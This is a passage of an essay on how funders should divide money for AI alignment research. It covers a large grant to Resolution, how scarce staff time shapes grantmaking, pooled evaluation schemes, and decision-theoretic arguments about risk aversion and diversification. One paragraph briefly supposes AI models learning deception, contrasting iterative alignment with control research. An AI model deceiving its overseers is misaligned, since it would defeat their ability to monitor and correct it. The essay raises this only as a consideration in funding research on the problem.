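Resolution argues for pursuing these bets in one organisation because they help each other. For example, learning theory might identify when in training an intervention matters most, while oversight research works out what the intervention should be. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and very capable AI is a few years away, they will have time for only a handful of exchanges. A single organisation can also spread across its projects the cost of the strict security that AI companies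 may require before they let outsiders use their best models. These benefits are reasons to think returns *increase* with size, at least up to a point, and a funder would lose them by dividing the same money among ten small groups.

The grant's terms reflect some caution about the point at which returns start to fall. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. This condition protects the funder against giving the organisation more than it can use, but does much less to protect against a failing research programme, since a team can hire well and use a lot of computing power while working on the wrong problem.

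The gain from hiring is also the least certain. Resolution admits that it may worsen the field's shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organisations. If half its senior staff would otherwise have done equally useful alignment work elsewhere, the grant adds only half of their expertise to the field. Resolution also plans to take few people who need substantial mentorship, although it wants the field to find other places for them. It will use a small part of the base grant to fund researchers elsewhere, which should offset some of the concentration.

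Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that AI tools can speed up its theoretical and experimental work. Until then, all of its bets, however different, depend on one funder's decision to keep funding them.

### When staff time is scarce

Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time. A grantmaker with plenty of money but little time has to consider how much good she does per hour as well as per dollar.

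Suppose it takes 100 hours to investigate a grant of any size. A $10 million grant would do 100 units of good, or 1 per $100,000. A $500,000 grant would do 10 units, or 2 per $100,000. The small grant is twice as good per dollar, but with 100 hours left the grantmaker can make only one of the two. To choose, she has to compare how much more good each grant would do than the same money spent elsewhere.

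| Good that $100,000 would do elsewhere | Net good of the $10 million grant | Net good of the $500,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 units | 5 | 5.25 |

She should make the large grant if money has no other very good use, but the small grant is slightly better if there are plenty of other uses for money that need little investigation. A shortage of staff therefore gives a rich funder reason to make fewer, larger grants even if smaller projects are better value, and more so as her budget grows faster than her team. This is separate from hits-based giving, since it would favour large grants even if every grant were sure to succeed.

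Coefficient Giving already behaves like this. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, to set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

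Faster decisions let each grantmaker consider more projects, which works against concentration, but they leave less time to discover that a proposal is weak. Careful investigation that improved the average quality of $1 billion in grants by 1% would be worth as much as another $10 million, so an extra grantmaker could easily be worth her salary. The speed of the Tsimerman grant seems easier to defend if later money depends on how the institute develops, since the first $10 million would then be a trial.

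Coefficient Giving also puts staff effort into gaps that nobody is filling. Its *Project Tailwind* looks for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A small donor could not recruit a founder and fund a whole organisation, but she could look for projects too small to be worth a large funder's attention. Assessing a researcher who needs $50,000 for six months is a poor use of time for someone responsible for tens of millions, but may be an excellent one for a donor who knows the researcher's work.

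### Sharing the work of evaluation

Funders can also respond to the shortage by having several people evaluate grants in parallel, or by sharing evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators in 2025, each of whom estimated the value of the next dollar to every application at different levels of funding. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator, so he could stop funding one evaluator's choices when another's looked better. This amounts to applying the equal-marginal-value rule first to evaluators and then to projects.

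The fund keeps its evaluators' views separate, which matters a lot for unusual projects. It recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which $1.561 million came from the three evaluators in its "Freedom" track. Six evaluators in the main track recommended only $46,000. The fund also ran a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone else's estimates, and this evaluator recommended nothing for the institute. It had only $3.58 million to allocate, so it could not have funded everything the others liked. Even so, a funder relying on average scores would probably have missed a project that some of its evaluators rated among the best.

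Estimates of this kind also help other donors. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund simulated where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 from an extra $5 million and $1.21 million from an extra $15 million. A donor whose views differ from Tallinn's can use such a list to see what Tallinn's money will not cover. The later part of the simulation is extrapolated, because Tallinn had not said how he would divide so large an addition among the evaluators.

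Lightcone Commons extends this approach to several funders at once. Each funder ranks the projects or evaluators she would support and says how far she would fund each before moving on to the next. When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

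If Alice and Bob are both honest, this rule would give them the result worth 13.5 to each. Alice would still do better by pretending not to care about their shared favourite, because Bob would then pay for all of it and she would get 16. Lightcone Commons acknowledges this temptation, noting that every charitable funder would like to give last. To avoid paying alone, Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others. In his post *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for both schemes, writes that the older one, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has been unusually successful at keeping people from gaming it. He worries that a wider circle of funders could damage the conditions in which he and other evaluators form their views, though this has not happened at the older fund.

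The way evaluators are paid gives him some reason to worry. Evaluators on the new platform receive 2% of the grants that funders make on their advice, so they have an incentive to recommend what large funders already like. The platform takes another 3%, but in exchange it saves funders a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a funder would need two or three hours if she brings her own evaluator, about ten if she chooses among the platform's evaluators, and about fifty if she assesses projects directly.

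For a donor with $100,000, saving forty hours is probably worth the $5,000 in fees. But if many donors save time by trusting the same few evaluators, they will tend to miss the same projects, and the field will lose some of the independent judgment that makes having several funders useful.

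## Caring about the world or about one's own difference

A funder may still want to spread her grants after accounting for diminishing returns, what she might learn and what other donors are doing, because she fears that all her grants will achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues argue that this fear is usually more about the funder's own contribution than about the people she hopes to help. If they are right, the fear gives a funder who cares only about doing good no reason to spread her money.

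The first premise of the case for backing a single project is that the funder cares about the world, not about her own part in improving it. This premise makes no practical difference if she is risk-neutral, but it matters a great deal if she dislikes risk.

### Mustafa's two charities

Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor called Mustafa who is deciding how to give $1,000 between the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bed nets save young children's lives, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, whose treatments for parasitic worms keep children in school. He thinks each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run, and that the malaria charity is slightly better on average. If he gives everything to one charity, there is a 50% chance that his money achieves nothing. If he splits the money, and the two charities succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 25%.

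The split makes sense if Mustafa dislikes spread in how much good his own $1,000 does, which Greaves and colleagues call difference-making risk aversion. Risk aversion about the world is a dislike of spread in how well everything turns out, including what he doesn't affect. It can lead to a quite different choice, because he is not the only donor.

Suppose that other people have already given $100 million to bed nets and $20 million to deworming. Suppose also that each dollar does one unit of good if the charity's approach works and none if it doesn't, and that the two approaches are equally likely to work. The total good done now depends much more on whether bed nets work than on whether deworming does. To keep the total as steady as possible, Mustafa should give his whole $1,000 to deworming. Splitting it would make his own contribution steadier but leave the world's total more variable.

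The same attitude can explain why another of their donors, Evie, prefers a health charity to reducing the risk of human extinction, even though she accepts that reducing extinction risk does more good on average. A gift from her to reduce that risk would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. This is a risk to her own contribution, and she can infer little from it about how risky the world will be.

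### Wanting to be the one who helps

A desire to make a difference can go wrong even when there is no uncertainty. In one of Greaves and colleagues' cases, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do a better job, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer and counts only what she does directly.

Greaves and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring a person's difference as how good the outcome is if she acts, minus how good it would be if she did nothing. By that measure, Jacinta does better by standing back. Most alignment funders already reason this way when they ask whether somebody else would have paid for a project.

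Even this measure has an odd consequence. Jon hears of a landslide in the next town and plans to help. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he should hope that the landslide is severe. But he can't choose how bad it is, so his preference does no harm, and he should help in either case. Such a preference causes practical problems when people have to choose among gambles.

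### Choosing a worse gamble

Greaves and colleagues first argue against difference-making risk aversion with a case they call "Swap and sweeten". A donor must choose an option before a fair coin lands. The table shows how good the world will be and how much of that is her doing, where x is a small bonus.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Her difference if heads | Her difference if tails |
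|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

B is better than C, because it is just as good on heads and better on tails. A and C both give the world an even chance of 10 and an even chance of 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, and someone who cares about the world has no reason to prefer one to the other. So C is as good as A, and B is better than A.

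B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching 20 + x. But A is certain to add 10, while B may add nothing, so a donor who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will choose A if x is small enough.

The bonus doesn't have to be very small. Suppose the donor values her difference at its square root, as in the earlier example of the investor. A is then worth √10, about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x). The two are equal when x is 20, so she prefers A for any smaller bonus. If x is 19, she chooses A even though B gives the world an average of 24.5 and A gives it 15.

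The 2022 working paper, an earlier version of Greaves and colleagues' 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, puts this limit at 2.5. That figure is right for a variant that Greaves used in a talk, where B also adds x if the coin lands heads. For the payoffs in the table the limit is 20, so the conflict with benevolence is much larger than the working paper suggests.

This objection doesn't assume that the donor should be risk-neutral. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes stochastic dominance as a minimal principle compatible with a very wide range of attitudes to risk. Anyone who maximises expected utility will respect it as long as she prefers the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one. A donor who was extremely risk-averse about the world would still choose B.

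The case resembles a real choice in alignment research. Heads stands for a future in which advanced AI turns out to be easy to align, and tails for one in which it is hard. If the funder does nothing, the world does better on heads than on tails. Option A is research that helps a little in both futures, while B is research that is wasted in the easy future but very valuable in the hard one. A funder who wants to be sure of having made a difference will undervalue B, even though B helps more than A in the hard future, when the world needs help most.

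### Two cautious donors

Greaves and colleagues' other argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between two interventions, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, equivalent to losing x lives. Risky has an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two Risky interventions are linked so that if both donors choose Risky, exactly one succeeds.

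| Lives saved, net of harm | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x, with even chances |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x, with even chances | 4 |

(The working paper prints "44 − 2x" in the first cell, which is a misprint.)

Rio and Renzo are certain to save four lives if both choose Risky, and fewer than four if both choose Safe. Yet a donor who is averse to risk in his own difference will choose Safe if the harm is small enough, which under the square-root rule means less than one life. If x is 0.9, both choose Safe and do the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives when they could have saved four.

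Talking to each other wouldn't help, because Rio's own difference is 2 − x if he chooses Safe, and four or nothing if he chooses Risky, whatever Renzo does. Neither of them would want to sign an agreement to choose Risky together. But two donors who were risk-averse about the world would be happy to sign, because the agreement is certain to save four lives.

People who care only about the world can also end up with a bad result, but Greaves and colleagues distinguish those cases from that of Rio and Renzo. Two friends who both prefer curry may meet for pizza because each expects the other to go there, but a phone call would solve their problem. Friends who disagree about the likely consequences of eating in each place may also choose badly, but the fault lies in their beliefs. The objection to Rio and Renzo is that, although they agree about all the facts, every pair of choices they could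 both be content with is certain to be worse than another pair they could have made. Greaves and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to risk-neutral donors who have the same values and probabilities.

It can happen to two donors who are both averse to risk about the world if one is more averse than the other. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest either that true benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, perhaps none, or that a mismatch between two people's attitudes is a different kind of failure. They don't claim the argument is conclusive. A sceptic can also say that neither Rio nor Renzo controls what the other does, so neither has done anything wrong. The sceptic would still have to answer "Swap and sweeten", which involves only one donor.

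Donors who dislike unknown probabilities can also make choices that together save fewer lives. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and one ball will be drawn from each. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves ten lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they will save more lives than if both choose the known urn. But a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the difference she herself makes may choose the known urn. Greaves and colleagues find no equivalent of "Swap and sweeten" for ambiguity aversion, so their case against it is weaker.

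Grantmakers can face Rio and Renzo's problem even when their projects aren't perfectly linked. Suppose that ten programme officers at different foundations make ten grants each. A modest grant has a 30% chance of doing 1 unit of good, a bold one has a 10% chance of doing 5, and all the results are independent. An officer who makes only modest grants has a 3% chance that they all fail, compared with 35% for one who makes only bold grants. If all ten officers make only modest grants, they do 30 units of good in total on average. If they all make only bold grants, they average 50 and do less than 30 only about 6% of the time. The risk of making bold grants looks alarming to each officer, but the risks largely cancel out across the field.

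### When the rest of the world is unknown

Someone might accept all this and still use difference-making risk aversion as a rule of thumb. A donor can roughly estimate what her grant will add, but has no idea how good the world will be as a whole. She might therefore do more good by focusing on what she knows, just as parents may do more good by looking after their own children than by trying to look after everyone's.

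"Swap and sweeten" shows when the rule is dangerous. Option B looks risky to the donor because it helps only on tails, but tails is also when the world would otherwise be in a bad state. By ignoring the background, she misses that B works like insurance. She could restrict the rule to grants whose success has nothing to do with how the rest of the world is going. The rule might then be reasonable for bed nets, but it is a poor fit for alignment research, whose value depends heavily on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

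Even an unrelated background can count against her. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that when people are uncertain enough about the background, a gamble with a higher expected value can become stochastically dominant even if it would not be on its own. Suppose one gift adds 1 unit for certain, and a bolder one has an even chance of adding 3 units or nothing. On their own, neither dominates, because the certain gift is more likely to add at least 1 unit and the bolder gift is more likely to add 3. Now suppose that the goodness of the rest of the world is on average 10 units from some middle value, with more extreme values steadily less likely (a Laplace distribution). The bolder gift now gives the world a better chance of reaching every level. For example, the chance of reaching the middle value is 56.5% with the bolder gift and 54.8% with the certain one.

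The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty. If very bad backgrounds were as rare as a bell curve implies, the certain gift would keep a small advantage at the lowest levels, and neither gift would dominate. Still, knowing little about the world may give a donor less reason to be cautious, because the less she knows, the less her own small gamble adds to the risk that the world already faces.

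### The value of having mattered

Perhaps people like Mustafa want something besides a better world. Greaves and colleagues suggest that they want their own lives to be meaningful, which would also explain Jacinta and Jon. Someone who has saved a child from malaria has done something significant, while someone who spent the same money on a danger that never arrived may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing.

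Greaves and colleagues doubt that this desire is stable, though they don't call it immoral. Most donors who talk about making a difference want their lives to have meaning *through* helping others. Once such a donor learns that her caution can leave others worse off, it seems strange for her to find more meaning in the caution than in the help. This argument is persuasive for donors who want to be benevolent, but it has little bearing on a donor who openly wants part of her giving to be for herself. She can split that part of her money without being confused.

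A defender could also deny that the desire is selfish. People object when someone else's money is wasted, even though the waste doesn't make their own lives less meaningful. If a foundation spent a billion dollars preparing for an AI disaster that was never going to happen, many onlookers would call it a tragic waste. They might be judging with hindsight, since a fire brigade is not wasteful in a year without fires, or they might think that people collectively should be reasonably sure of accomplishing something with what they spend.

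That version of the view is more attractive, and it avoids the problem raised by the case of Rio and Renzo. If the two men disliked risk in the difference they make together, they would choose Risky, because jointly they would be certain to save four lives. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo and not everyone who is trying to help. The larger the group, the closer its members come to caring simply about how the world turns out, and the less reason each has to reduce the risk in her own grants.

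### Repairing the view

*Better difference-making views*, an essay by a writer who sympathises with difference-making risk aversion, raises further objections to the view and then tries to repair it. One objection is that the view gives doing nothing a special status by measuring every other option against it, which someone who cares only about consequences has no obvious reason to do.

Weighing the harm one might cause more heavily than the harm one might prevent can lead a donor to do nothing, because almost any action could backfire. Suppose there is an even chance of a tornado whether or not she acts, but acting changes the conditions that determine whether one strikes. Her action is as likely to cause a tornado as to prevent one. The world's prospects are the same either way, but she does nothing because she gives more weight to the harm she might cause. An alignment grant changes who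 works on what and which ideas spread, and it could backfire in many ways that nobody can foresee, so a funder who weighed harms this way might never make one.

The view also makes it hard to justify steering a funder away from risk. If a donor persuades a large funder to replace a risky grant with a safer one, she may make the outcome worse, because the risky grant might have succeeded. Her advice is therefore risky in terms of her own difference, even though it leads to a safer grant.

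The essay proposes several repairs, and each gives something up. One, called statewise sorting, ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing leads to 0 at worst and 10 at best, A leads to 10 and 20, and B leads to 10 and 20 + x. A then adds 10 at both ranks, while B adds 10 at the worst and 10 + x at the best, so the donor correctly prefers B. But she no longer measures what her action changes in any actual circumstance, which was the appeal of the view, and she must again consider the whole background. In the example of the bolder gift, sorting would lead her to choose that gift, because it improves the world's prospects at every rank.

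Another repair uses an S-shaped curve, which gives less than proportional weight to large harms as well as large gains. The donor is then indifferent in the tornado case, as she should be. But the curve doesn't always stop her from choosing a dominated option. The essay suggests the arctangent, which levels off at about 1.57. Applied directly to the numbers in "Swap and sweeten", it makes A's certain 10 units worth 1.47 and can never make B worth more than 0.79, so she would choose A however large the bonus was. Stretching the curve so that it levels off later reduces the problem, but somebody has to decide how far to stretch it.

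The donor could also compare each option with a random choice among all of them, or with every other option in turn, instead of with doing nothing. Her preference between two grants could then depend on whether a third was available, even if she had no intention of making it. Comparing every option in turn can also make her bolder than a risk-neutral donor, even if she adopted the view to justify caution. Suppose she can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the gamble, the certain option has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives, and a donor who gives extra weight to large losses may take the gamble to avoid that.

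### Risk profiles in practice

Some grantmaking advice now explicitly includes these attitudes. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare good causes, distinguishes dislike of the worst states of the world from dislike of making no difference. In May 2026 it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's fund for frontier AI. Its model scores each fund under eight risk profiles, from risk neutrality to strong aversion to causing harm.

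According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the risk-averse profiles can penalise a fund for its chance of having no impact. They apply to the range of good that the fund itself might do, not to the ways the world might turn out, so they are a form of difference-making risk aversion. In one worked example, Rethink Priorities applies a profile that discounts the most optimistic results. GiveWell's score falls by about 1%, from 20,024 to 19,796. The AI fund's score starts out vastly higher than GiveWell's but falls from 1.1 × 10³⁰ to −2.7 × 10³¹, which makes the fund look harmful.

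The AI fund falls so far because its positive score depends on rare and enormous successes, which the model discounts while still counting possible harms in full. The donor's reason for wanting the discount matters. If she thinks the model exaggerates those successes, she is correcting an estimate, as a risk-neutral donor would. If she believes the estimate but wants the discount so that her money is less likely to be wasted, the objections to difference-making risk aversion apply to her. Rethink Priorities starts its discount at the top 2.5% of results and describes that threshold as a judgment call.

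### A programme officer's fear

A programme officer who fears that all her alignment grants will fail can learn what she fears by asking whether another funder's success would relieve her. Suppose again that each agenda has a 50% chance of resting on a true assumption, that each project in an agenda has a 20% chance of success if its assumption is true, and that one success is enough. Other funders already support nine projects in agenda A and none in agenda B, and the officer can make five grants.

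| Where she puts her five grants | Chance that at least one project in the field succeeds | Chance that all five of hers fail |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 48% | 66% |
| Two in A, three in B | 59% | 62% |
| All in B | 62% | 66% |

She should split her grants if she wants at least one of them to succeed, but put all five in B if she wants the problem solved, even though her own grants are then more likely to fail together. If she judges only by her own record, adding to a crowded agenda looks the same as filling a gap, because either way there is a 66% chance that all her grants fail.

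Her employer may be making the fear worse. If an officer's job depends on having at least one success to point to, she has a personal reason to split her funding, however benevolent she is. A foundation could reduce that pressure by assessing its officers' grants together, or by asking what each grant added to work that others were already funding.

She may instead fear that all alignment research will fail, including the research she funds. Buchak thinks a purely altruistic person can reasonably have this fear about the world, and neither "Swap and sweeten" nor the case of Rio and Renzo counts against it. It would lead her to look at what the whole field is neglecting, rather than make her own portfolio safer, and perhaps to make five grants that will probably all fail.

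## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes and unknown probabilities

A funder who fears that alignment research as a whole will fail is worried about the world rather than her own record. She rejects the second premise of the case for backing a single project, that she should rank gambles by the expected goodness of the world. She might instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, or be cautious when she cannot settle on a probability. Either attitude can give her a reason to split her money among projects, even if each dollar given to a project does as much good as the last.

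### Weighing the levels of good

Risk-weighted expected utility treats a gamble as a series of steps up from its worst outcome. The funder is certain of at least the worst outcome, and has some chance of climbing to each better one. Expected value multiplies each step by the chance of reaching it. Buchak lets the funder multiply it by a weight instead, which a "risk function" r calculates from the chance. If the possible outcomes in rising order are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, P₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and P₃ is the chance of getting at least u₃, the gamble is worth

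u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r must leave chances of 0 and 1 unchanged and never fall as the chance rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance gets a weight of 25% and a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%, so unlikely good outcomes count for much less. With this function, a gamble is worth what the funder would get on average if she played it twice and kept the worse result.

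In the earlier example of two charities, a donor has $200, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. If she gives everything to charity A, she is certain of 2 units and has a 50% chance of 2 more, which is worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. If she gives $100 to each, she is certain of 2 units and has a 75% chance of at least 3 and a 25% chance of 4, which is worth 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625.

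| How the two approaches are linked | Everything to A | $100 to each |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Their results are independent | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Exactly one of them works | 2.5 | 3 |

The expected value is 3 in every case, so a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent throughout. Buchak points out that research programmes can come close to the case in the last row. For example, two approaches to treating cancer or Alzheimer's disease may rest on opposing theories of its cause, at most one of which is right.

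The risk-averse donor will also give up some expected good for a steadier result. If A's chance is 60% and B's is 50%, splitting her money instead of giving everything to A lowers the expected good from 3.2 to 3.1. But by her rule the split is worth 2.73 and giving only to A is worth 2.72, so she splits. If B's chance falls below 49%, she gives everything to A.

This attitude lowers the value of long shots much more than that of concentrated portfolios. Karnofsky's grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths would be worth only 50 deaths prevented, compared with 500 for the grant that is certain to work. A funder therefore can't use the p² rule to justify spreading her grants while continuing hits-based giving. Risk aversion doesn't always favour spreading either. If a third charity did exactly 1.5 units of good per $100, the cautious donor would give it everything, because adding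 either of the others would only make the result less certain.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The p² rule still requires the donor to know the odds. An ambiguity-averse donor may have only a range of plausible odds, and one common rule for her is called α-maximin. She works out the expected value of each option under every plausible probability, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest results:

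α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

If α is 0, she judges each option by its worst plausible expected value. If α is 0.5, she is neutral about ambiguity.

Suppose exactly one of the two charities' approaches works, and the chance that it is A's is between 25% and 75%. Giving everything to A then does between 2.5 and 3.5 units of good on average, while splitting the money does 3 whatever the true odds are. The most cautious donor values giving everything to A at 2.5 and splitting at 3, so she splits. A donor with α at 0.25 values giving everything to A at 2.75 and also prefers to split.

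She gains from splitting only because the unknown probabilities constrain each other. If each charity's chance could be anywhere from 25% to 75% regardless of the other's, both could be 25%. Splitting would then do as little as 2.5 on average, the same as giving to one charity, so she would gain nothing from it. A donor who weights outcomes by p² would still benefit from splitting if the results were independent, because she is hedging against bad luck rather than bad odds.

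Some alignment agendas rest on opposed views of how AI systems will fail. Iterative alignment, for instance, relies on deception being hard for models to learn, while control research prepares for models that already deceive. If experts disagree about how likely models are to learn deception, an ambiguity-averse funder can hedge by supporting both, since a higher estimate makes control research look better and iterative alignment look worse.

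Splitting protects less if both agendas might fail for some other reason. If the chance of that could be as high as 30%, splitting does at least 2.7 units on average in the example, still better than 2.5. If it could be as high as 50%, the advantage disappears.

Buchak supports the use of ranges with an example from climate science. When three plausible models give different probabilities of a drastic rise in sea level, scientists generally report the range rather than the average. But the most cautious version of α-maximin uses only the worst figure in the range. If twenty forecasters put A's chance at 50% and one puts it at 5%, a donor who counts every forecast as plausible values A at 2.1, the same as if she had only the 5% forecast. There are many extreme forecasts about alignment, so a funder using this rule would first have to decide whose estimates to take seriously, and that decision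 might matter more than the rule.

### When a cautious giver should not split

These results assume that the only uncertainty is whether the charities' approaches work. Buchak describes three situations in which a risk-averse giver may prefer to concentrate her money because of other things happening in the world.

One is that a project may insure against a danger that already exists. In Buchak's example, charity A distributes vitamins that work only if a certain disease is present. Suppose the disease has a 50% chance of being present and would make the world 3 units worse. B's approach has an independent 50% chance of working. The table shows how good the world would be and what each plan is worth under the p² rule.

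| Plan | Disease, B works | Disease, B fails | No disease, B works | No disease, B fails | Worth to a cautious donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| $100 to each | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Everything to B | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three plans average 1.5, but the cautious donor should give everything to A, because it does the most good when the world is in trouble. The same reasoning could apply to the two alignment agendas. If deceptive models would make the future much more dangerous, control research is most useful in that future. A funder who gives extra weight to that future may want to concentrate on control, even though ambiguity aversion gave her a reason to support both agendas.

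In Mustafa's situation, other donors already favour one project. If they have given A at least $200 more than B, a risk-averse donor with $200 should give it all to B. For example, if the others have given $200 to A and nothing to B, she values the total good from everyone's money at 5.25 if she gives everything to B, 5.125 if she splits her money and 5 if she gives everything to A.

In the remaining case, the rest of the world may be so uncertain that the risk in a donor's own gift hardly matters. This applies to far more donors.

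### Why a wide background makes caution pointless

The earlier example of the bolder gift showed that uncertainty about the rest of the world can settle the choice between two gambles. Christian Tarsney explains why in *Exceeding Expectations* by comparing doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives and an even chance of costing one. For any target for the total number of lives saved worldwide, a successful gamble makes up the shortfall if the rest of the world is one or two lives short. A failed gamble brings the total below the target if the rest of the world reaches it exactly.

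Success and failure are equally likely, so the comparison depends only on the chances of the totals where the gamble could make a difference. If the uncertainty about the rest of the world covers hundreds of lives, the total without the gamble is almost equally likely to be one life short of a given target, two short, or exactly on it. The gamble can help in the first two cases and hurt in the third. The same is true of every other target, so the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any level of good than doing nothing does. It therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing, and a donor should take it however much extra weight she gives to bad outcomes.

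This requires that the chances of extremely bad totals shrink fairly slowly, as they do in a Laplace distribution. Tarsney works through a case where this holds and there is a 95% chance that the good done by the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of its average. A donor is offered a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. The gamble saves more lives than it loses on average if the chance of saving two is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%, so a cautious donor may refuse it only when the chance is between those figures.

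The same method applies to the charities with chances of 60% and 50%. The cautious donor narrowly preferred to split when she considered her gift alone. But if the goodness of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation above about 3.5 units, giving everything to A dominates splitting. That threshold is less than the 4 units of good her whole gift can do at most. If A's chance is only 52%, the standard deviation has to be above about 18 units. Even the long shot from the start, a 10% chance of doing 120 units of good, dominates a certain 10 units once the standard deviation passes about 410. Very improbable successes are harder to justify this way. When Tarsney changes the gamble to save 2,000 lives instead of two, it is worth taking on average if the chance of success is above 0.025%, but dominates only above about 0.3%.

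Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proved that for any gamble with limited gains and losses and a positive average, some amount of background risk makes accepting it stochastically dominant. They calculated that someone should accept a coin flip that wins $550 or loses $500 if the rest of her wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $7,785. For a person with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market, the standard deviation over a year is about $15,000. Yet in a survey they cite of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical offer of that coin flip. Mu and colleagues argue that the clients must have judged it in isolation. A funder who assesses her grants without considering the rest of the world may be making the same mistake.

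If uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a bell curve, neither option dominates, but most of the effect of caution still disappears. When the two charities have equal and independent chances, a donor who uses the p² rule would give up 0.125 units to split her donation if nothing else were uncertain. She would give up only about 0.014 units if the rest of the world has a standard deviation of 10 units, and about 0.0014 if it is 100 units.

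A donor who cares about how good the world is, and not about the difference she makes, has to consider even her uncertainty about distant events when she divides her grants. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty should be very wide, because nobody knows how many beings the universe contains or how well their lives go. It should also have thick tails, because if she thinks several distributions are possible, the one with the thickest tails supplies almost all the probability of extreme totals of value, even if she thinks it unlikely to be right.

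### Small givers and dominant funders

Risk aversion gives a small donor very little reason to split her giving, because the uncertainty in the rest of the world dwarfs her gift and other donors have usually left some project underfunded. Buchak notes that uncertainty is narrower for someone who cares about a single cause or place. A donor who only wants to improve AI safety therefore has more reason to hedge, but caring only about AI safety means ignoring everything else that is good or bad in the world.

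Buchak thinks diversification is still required when large groups together give enough money for uncertainty about the rest of the world to matter less. A funder that supplies much of a field's money is partly in that position. It cannot count on others to support the agendas it leaves out, so if it wants the field to hedge, it has to do much of the hedging itself. But a large share of alignment funding is still small compared with everything else that could go well or badly in the world. Even for Coefficient Giving, the risk in grants that bought ordinary benefits, such as lives saved one at a time, would be far smaller than the uncertainty about everything else.

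Tarsney's result covers only background uncertainty that is unrelated to the choice and its results, but the value of alignment work depends on the danger from AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, which would make the world 1,000 units worse. One grant adds 2 units of good if AI is dangerous, and another adds 2.2 units if it is safe. The grant for the safe future does 10% more good on average, but it stochastically dominates only if the unrelated uncertainty is wide compared with the catastrophe, not just with the grants. Under a Laplace distribution, the standard deviation would need to be about 15,000 units.

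If the catastrophe is human extinction, the only uncertainty wide enough may be about the size of the universe and what lives in it. A funder who finds that too speculative can still be cautious, but her caution would lead her to favour the grant that helps when AI is dangerous. It wouldn't in itself be a reason to spread her funding.

### Whether it is reasonable to be cautious for others

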